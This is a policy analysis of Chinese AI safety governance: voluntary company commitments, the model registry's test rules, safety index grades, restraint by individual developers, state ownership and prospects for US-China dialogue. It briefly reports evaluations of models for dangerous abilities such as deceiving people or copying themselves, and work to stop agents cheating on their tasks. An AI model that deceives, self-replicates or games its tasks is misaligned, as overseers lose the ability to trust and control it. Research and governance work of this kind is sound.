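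Singer found that some of the wording was identical to the Seoul text. The main difference is that the Seoul signatories promised to set thresholds for severe risks and decide in advance what to do if a model crossed them, while each Chinese signatory promises only to choose its own "realistic" baseline for risk. The Chinese text goes further on data security, and its signatories also promise appropriate precautions when they publish a model's weights.

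A promise tests coordination only if someone could gain by breaking it. A large company that already has a safety team loses nothing by promising to have one. By contrast, a promise to give outside experts two months to test any model with strong hacking skills before its release could have delayed a model like Zhipu's GLM-5.3. The Chinese commitments set no minimum testing period.

Such pledges may also be less voluntary than they look. According to Singer, pledges that the Alliance organised in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company might therefore sign to prepare for regulation, or to stay on good terms with a ministry, whatever its competitors do.

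### Did DeepSeek drop out?

The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutes, released a revised version of the commitments in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. AI Frontiers described DeepSeek as conspicuously absent from this second round. If DeepSeek had signed in December and dropped out seven months later, after R1 made it famous, that would suggest competition had weakened its commitment. Others have replied that the second document was only a plan for future work, and that DeepSeek and other large companies had recently disclosed how they were carrying out the first version.

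The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which led work on both versions, has published enough to settle most of this dispute. Its July 2025 statement gives the full text of the revised version and names research institutes as the sponsors. The statement lists no company signatories, so nothing about DeepSeek can be inferred from its absence. The revised version contains seven full commitments, including a new one on international cooperation and a revised one on preventing misuse of AI in high-risk situations, so it is more than a work plan.

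In its January 2026 report on AI safety governance, the Academy counted 22 signatories to the original commitments. Eighteen companies disclosed a total of 43 safety practices in July 2025. DeepSeek was plausibly one of them, but this is unconfirmed because the Academy didn't name the 18.

Eighteen out of 22 is a high rate for a voluntary scheme, but the disclosures contain little. If each practice belonged to only one company, the companies would average 2.4 practices each across six commitments. In its *Special Edition* (2025), Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, found the disclosures generic and short on detail about individual companies. Concordia AI also identified the five newest signatories: Honor and Vivo, which make phones; ZTE, which makes telecoms equipment; and Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, which sell cybersecurity. None of the five is a contender, so their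 signing doesn't extend the scheme to any more developers near the frontier.

The Academy acknowledges that the scheme still needs outside testing to confirm that the disclosures are true. It also says that information about flaws, incidents and defences is scattered across companies, so developers can't easily learn from each other's mistakes. The same report describes some early efforts to share more. In the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI exchange examples of how testers broke their models. In China, the Academy runs a database to which security companies and independent researchers can report flaws in AI systems. This difference slightly supports the talent-scarcity argument, because a small group of American companies organised its own sharing, while in China a government institute set up the database. But this kind of sharing is an easy form of cooperation,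 since it doesn't require anyone to slow down.

Chinese companies do share one safety benchmark, which the Academy runs with more than 30 other organisations. It has over a million test items and uses more than 20 methods of attack. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes the Academy's July 2025 tests of 15 coding models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. The Academy rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium and two as high. It kept most of the results anonymous.

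Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to take part, but it also protects a careless developer from losing customers. In economic theory, an agreement among many firms lasts only if cheating is detected quickly. The Academy planned to publicise its 2026 results and give certificates to the companies that registered. That would help, but a developer expecting a bad result could choose not to register.

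### What the model registry checks

The model registry is the nearest thing China has to a safety rule that binds every developer. A company first tests its own service and submits the results, and officials then run tests of their own. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks in five groups:

- content that violates "core socialist values"
- discrimination
- commercial misconduct, such as stealing trade secrets
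- violations of people's rights, including privacy
- answers too inaccurate or unreliable for sensitive uses, such as medicine

Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When they check a sample of 1,000 answers by hand, at least 900 must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of the ordinary questions it should answer. The last limit stops a developer from passing by making its model refuse nearly everything.

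These checks remove part of the incentive to race. A developer that spent three months on testing while its competitors did none would fall three months behind them, but nobody falls behind if everyone has to test. The regulator has processed more than 6,000 filings, so the large number of developers has not prevented it from enforcing the rule.

But the registry covers few of the risks that worry people who want to slow frontier AI development. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that contacts close to the regulators describe safety mainly as security and control of information, with much less attention to AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Developers rarely prioritize loss of control, meaning an AI system that people can no longer direct or stop. They see safety mostly as complying with rules they already find burdensome.

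A model can satisfy China's content rules by avoiding political topics and still help someone break into a company's computers. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that parts of the state's idea of safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. A model trained to refuse prohibited requests may also refuse some dangerous ones, but this isn't guaranteed.

Another weakness is that the checks apply before a public service launches, whereas some of the worst risks could arise while a company uses a model internally. The registry also misses most updated versions. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who has advised on Chinese AI rules, told the Simon Institute that the rules don't require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. According to ChinAI's summary, Zhang said the system depends mainly on researchers acting ethically and promptly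 reporting problems to the government.

### New rules in 2026

The government began to take a wider view of AI risk in 2026. At the World AI Conference in July, Xi Jinping warned about loss of control and called for new laws, technical monitoring of risks and emergency response mechanisms. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that this was his first known mention of loss of control specifically for AI. She adds that he may not have meant what AI safety researchers mean by the term, since Chinese officials use "control" in contexts ranging from politics to cybersecurity.

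Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group attributes the change to the improved capability of Chinese models. While the models were far behind, officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and concentrated on regulating applications. Now that the models are closer to the frontier, the problem is no longer distant. If Lu is right, attention to safety would have increased whether China had three contenders or eight.

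In September, China's AI regulator drew attention to loss of control and the use of AI in biology, and the national cybersecurity standards committee issued version 3.0 of its AI safety framework, according to Concordia AI. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* covers eight proposed standards for agents and a third group of legal scholars to draft an AI law. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that the government may introduce rules for published models that vary with each model's risk.

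Most of these are frameworks, drafts or proposals. In *AI Policy in China*, Ng, a policy specialist at Concordia AI, separates Chinese AI policy into layers, from binding regulations to voluntary standards. The newer risks appear mostly in the less binding layers. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects more testing before release and stricter limits on what developers can release. In July, though, the requirements for foundation models, the general-purpose models that applications run on, were still modest.

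China also lacks an evaluator with clear power over private developers. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, had no dedicated staff or budget in its first year and mainly represented China abroad, though it looks like a counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe a government increasingly intent on using AI for economic growth.

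Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of its members, has some of the country's strongest technical evaluators. In 2025 it worked with Concordia AI to test 18 leading models for dangerous abilities, such as deceiving people or copying themselves. However, Graylin and colleagues found little sign that the laboratory could demand access to an unreleased model from Alibaba or DeepSeek. It also trains its own models, so a developer might reasonably refuse to give a competitor its best unreleased work.

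### How individual developers compare

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, gave low grades to all three Chinese developers it covered. The Institute is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts, one of them based in Beijing, graded nine companies on public evidence and the companies' answers to a survey. The table shows the highest-scoring company and the five lowest, with overall scores (out of 4.3) in brackets.

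| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | B |
| Zhipu | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F |

Current harms, which covers safety test results, privacy and the record of real incidents, was the best or joint-best category for each of the three Chinese companies. Zhipu and Alibaba scored higher there than the American company Meta. All three did much worse on assessing dangerous abilities before release. This is roughly what one would expect from companies that follow Chinese rules and do little beyond them, and the Institute says their grades largely reflect Chinese regulation. It uses the phrase "complete passivity" for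 leaving the existential risks of advanced AI entirely to the government.

The grades measure disclosure as well as conduct, so a developer that tested its models carefully but published nothing would still get a poor grade. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer the survey. The Institute tried to limit this bias against developers that disclose little by giving the experts an explanation of Chinese regulation. The grades cover only three of the eight contenders, because the Institute left out Moonshot, MiniMax, ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi.

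Even with those limits, the index counts against the idea that crowding explains poor safety practice. The American developer xAI failed, as did Mistral, the leading European developer, which has far fewer domestic rivals than DeepSeek. The highest-scoring companies do come from the less crowded American field, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally as they approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. If having few developers were enough to produce restraint, those promises should have been easier to keep.

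Concordia AI also monitors the risks of frontier models. Its report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving, while progress on safety against loss of control had stalled. In August, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI had launched a new version of its monitoring platform in July, so part of the increase may come from the change in method. But risk probably did rise, because models had become much better at finding software flaws.

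Some Chinese developers have shown restraint without any agreement to do so. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages, ByteDance set up a new safety department, and DeepSeek has worked on preventing agents from cheating on their tasks, according to Concordia AI's autumn briefings. A staged release is a real precaution for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

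Moonshot appears to have gone further. It removed cyber-attack material from the training data before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, and accepted a measurable loss of capability. Concordia AI covered the change in October, using the phrase "Kimi curbs cyber offense". This is stronger evidence of restraint than signing a general promise, since Moonshot gave up an ability that its rivals were free to keep. The loss can't have been crippling, because K3.1 Pro still beat every American model on one coding test.

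Moonshot had a large lead over the other Chinese developers at the time, and the model by Armstrong and colleagues predicts that a developer with a comfortable lead will take more care. But Moonshot was well behind its American competitors, and Zhipu took precautions over GLM-5.3 without a similar lead. Both companies may instead have been responding to official concern. Chinese regulators had begun to talk about dangerous capabilities, and American officials were already alarmed about Kimi K3. One or two cases can't show which explanation is right, but they show that a developer in a crowded field can still take some precautions.

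### Can the state restrain a crowded field?

The central government's campaign against involution, or frantic competition, shows how hard it is for officials to restrain companies. A study by the political scientist Ling Chen, summarised in ChinAI, found that local officials and companies in the property and electric car industries had creative ways around the campaign. Some bought export data to make their figures look better, and others kept going by paying suppliers late. Local officials still had growth targets to meet.

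AI has the same division of interests. Graylin and colleagues report that regional leaders are judged on jobs, growth in businesses and tax revenue, innovation and social stability. A leader can cite a successful local model as evidence of at least two of these, but a disaster prevented by longer testing would not show up in any of them.

In 2026 the campaign produced rules on costs, but they cover industrial goods and would be hard to extend to tokens. If officials banned developers from selling below cost, whether DeepSeek was breaking the rule would depend on how much of its spending on research, training and its free chatbot they counted. Its API customers paid nearly six times what it cost to serve them, yet the company as a whole spent about 2.5 yuan for every yuan it earned.

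Cheaper tokens aren't the main safety problem. *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's leading theory journal, has urged internet platforms to leave price wars and invest in AI. For Alibaba and Meituan, which compete in meal delivery and also train language models, that would mean moving money from delivery discounts to research and chips. This might end a wasteful price war in meal delivery but speed up the AI race. The state can restrain competition it considers useless while encouraging competition it wants, so a successful campaign against involution wouldn't be evidence that the state would slow AI.

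The government has more success when companies need its permission. Officials can delay a chatbot's launch without watching every engineer, but they find it much harder to influence decisions that leave no public trace, such as how long a team tests a model for its own use. Unlike the campaign in electric cars, frontier rules would need to cover only about a dozen companies. A regulator that has handled thousands of filings could handle a dozen serious safety reviews a few times a year. It would be harder to find people who can tell whether a frontier model is dangerous and to give them the authority to delay it.

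Ownership could give the state another way to monitor and influence developers. After the October 2026 funding round, state investors held about 27 per cent of DeepSeek, although Liang Wenfeng kept control. A large shareholder can usually learn more about a company than an outsider, and the company has reason to listen to an investor it may need again. Even before that round, Graylin and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek's value rested partly on its status as a national champion and the expectation of state support.

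In theory, a shareholder with stakes in several rivals should want them to compete less. If one state fund owned 27 per cent of two developers, and the first took 100 million yuan of profit from the second, the fund would gain 27 million and lose 27 million, so it would have no reason to want the first developer to rush a release for that profit. But if a different city owned a share of each developer, each city would want its own company to win. Chinese AI is closer to the second case, because dozens of provincial and city governments back different companies.

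Central and local governments are seeking shares in start-ups, according to Graylin and colleagues, but firms that want to expand abroad often resist because foreign customers and governments may distrust a state-owned supplier. This gives a developer like Moonshot a commercial reason to limit government influence. The state may therefore have the least influence as an owner over the companies that do best abroad, although it can still regulate them.

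### Agreement with the United States

American proposals to slow AI depend on China. By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that each wanted other developers, including Chinese ones, to stop at the same time under terms everyone could verify. None of them promised to stop first. In his autumn essays on pacing the frontier, Dario Amodei likewise treated dealings with authoritarian governments as a separate step.

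Comments by Chinese developers and experts in July suggest that such proposals will meet resistance. Graylin and colleagues think that proposals about loss of control are unlikely to gain support in China, while plans to stop criminals from using AI for cyber-attacks or biological and chemical weapons have a better chance. Several of their contacts argued that if the United States cared about safety, it would let China have more computing power, since developers with few chips are more likely to cut corners on testing.

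That argument is convenient for companies that want more chips, and the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggests that a crowded field might use them to move faster instead. Still, the Chinese side has a real objection to a simultaneous pause. If everyone stopped on the same day, Chinese developers would stay about seven months behind the Americans and give up a chance to catch up.

Xi's warning about loss of control and the change in official attitudes make some common ground possible. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes how Chinese officials first dismissed Anthropic's Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills, as American hype, then became concerned that such systems could put China at risk. At the July conference, Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, told Sixth Tone that he had noticed more discussion of cybersecurity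 in China.

Donald Trump and Xi agreed to a new dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The record of earlier talks is poor. Melanie Hart, a former State Department official, said in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) that China had used talks under the Biden administration mainly to gather information about the United States, and had often sent diplomats without technical knowledge of AI. Hart gives only the American side, but her account fits the two governments' different aims. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treats the dialogue partly as a way to steady the wider relationship, while the Americans see it more as a specialised channel for discussing security risks.

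*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical methods, without formal negotiation, on shared problems such as cyber-attacks, weapons and unreliable systems. The exchange would exclude export controls. Graylin and colleagues similarly argue for shared definitions of AI incidents and for tests that both countries recognise. They cite the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for how American and Soviet ships should behave near each other even though neither navy trusted the other. Several of their Chinese contacts also supported an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

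None of these steps would require eight Chinese developers to bargain with their American rivals. If the governments agreed on a test, each could make its own companies take it. China already has a system for approving public AI services, but it doesn't give an independent evaluator access to models before release. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) warns that without agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and act on the results, an agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". Before Chinese officials could promise that every frontier model would pass a shared test, they would have to give someone the power to examine the models.
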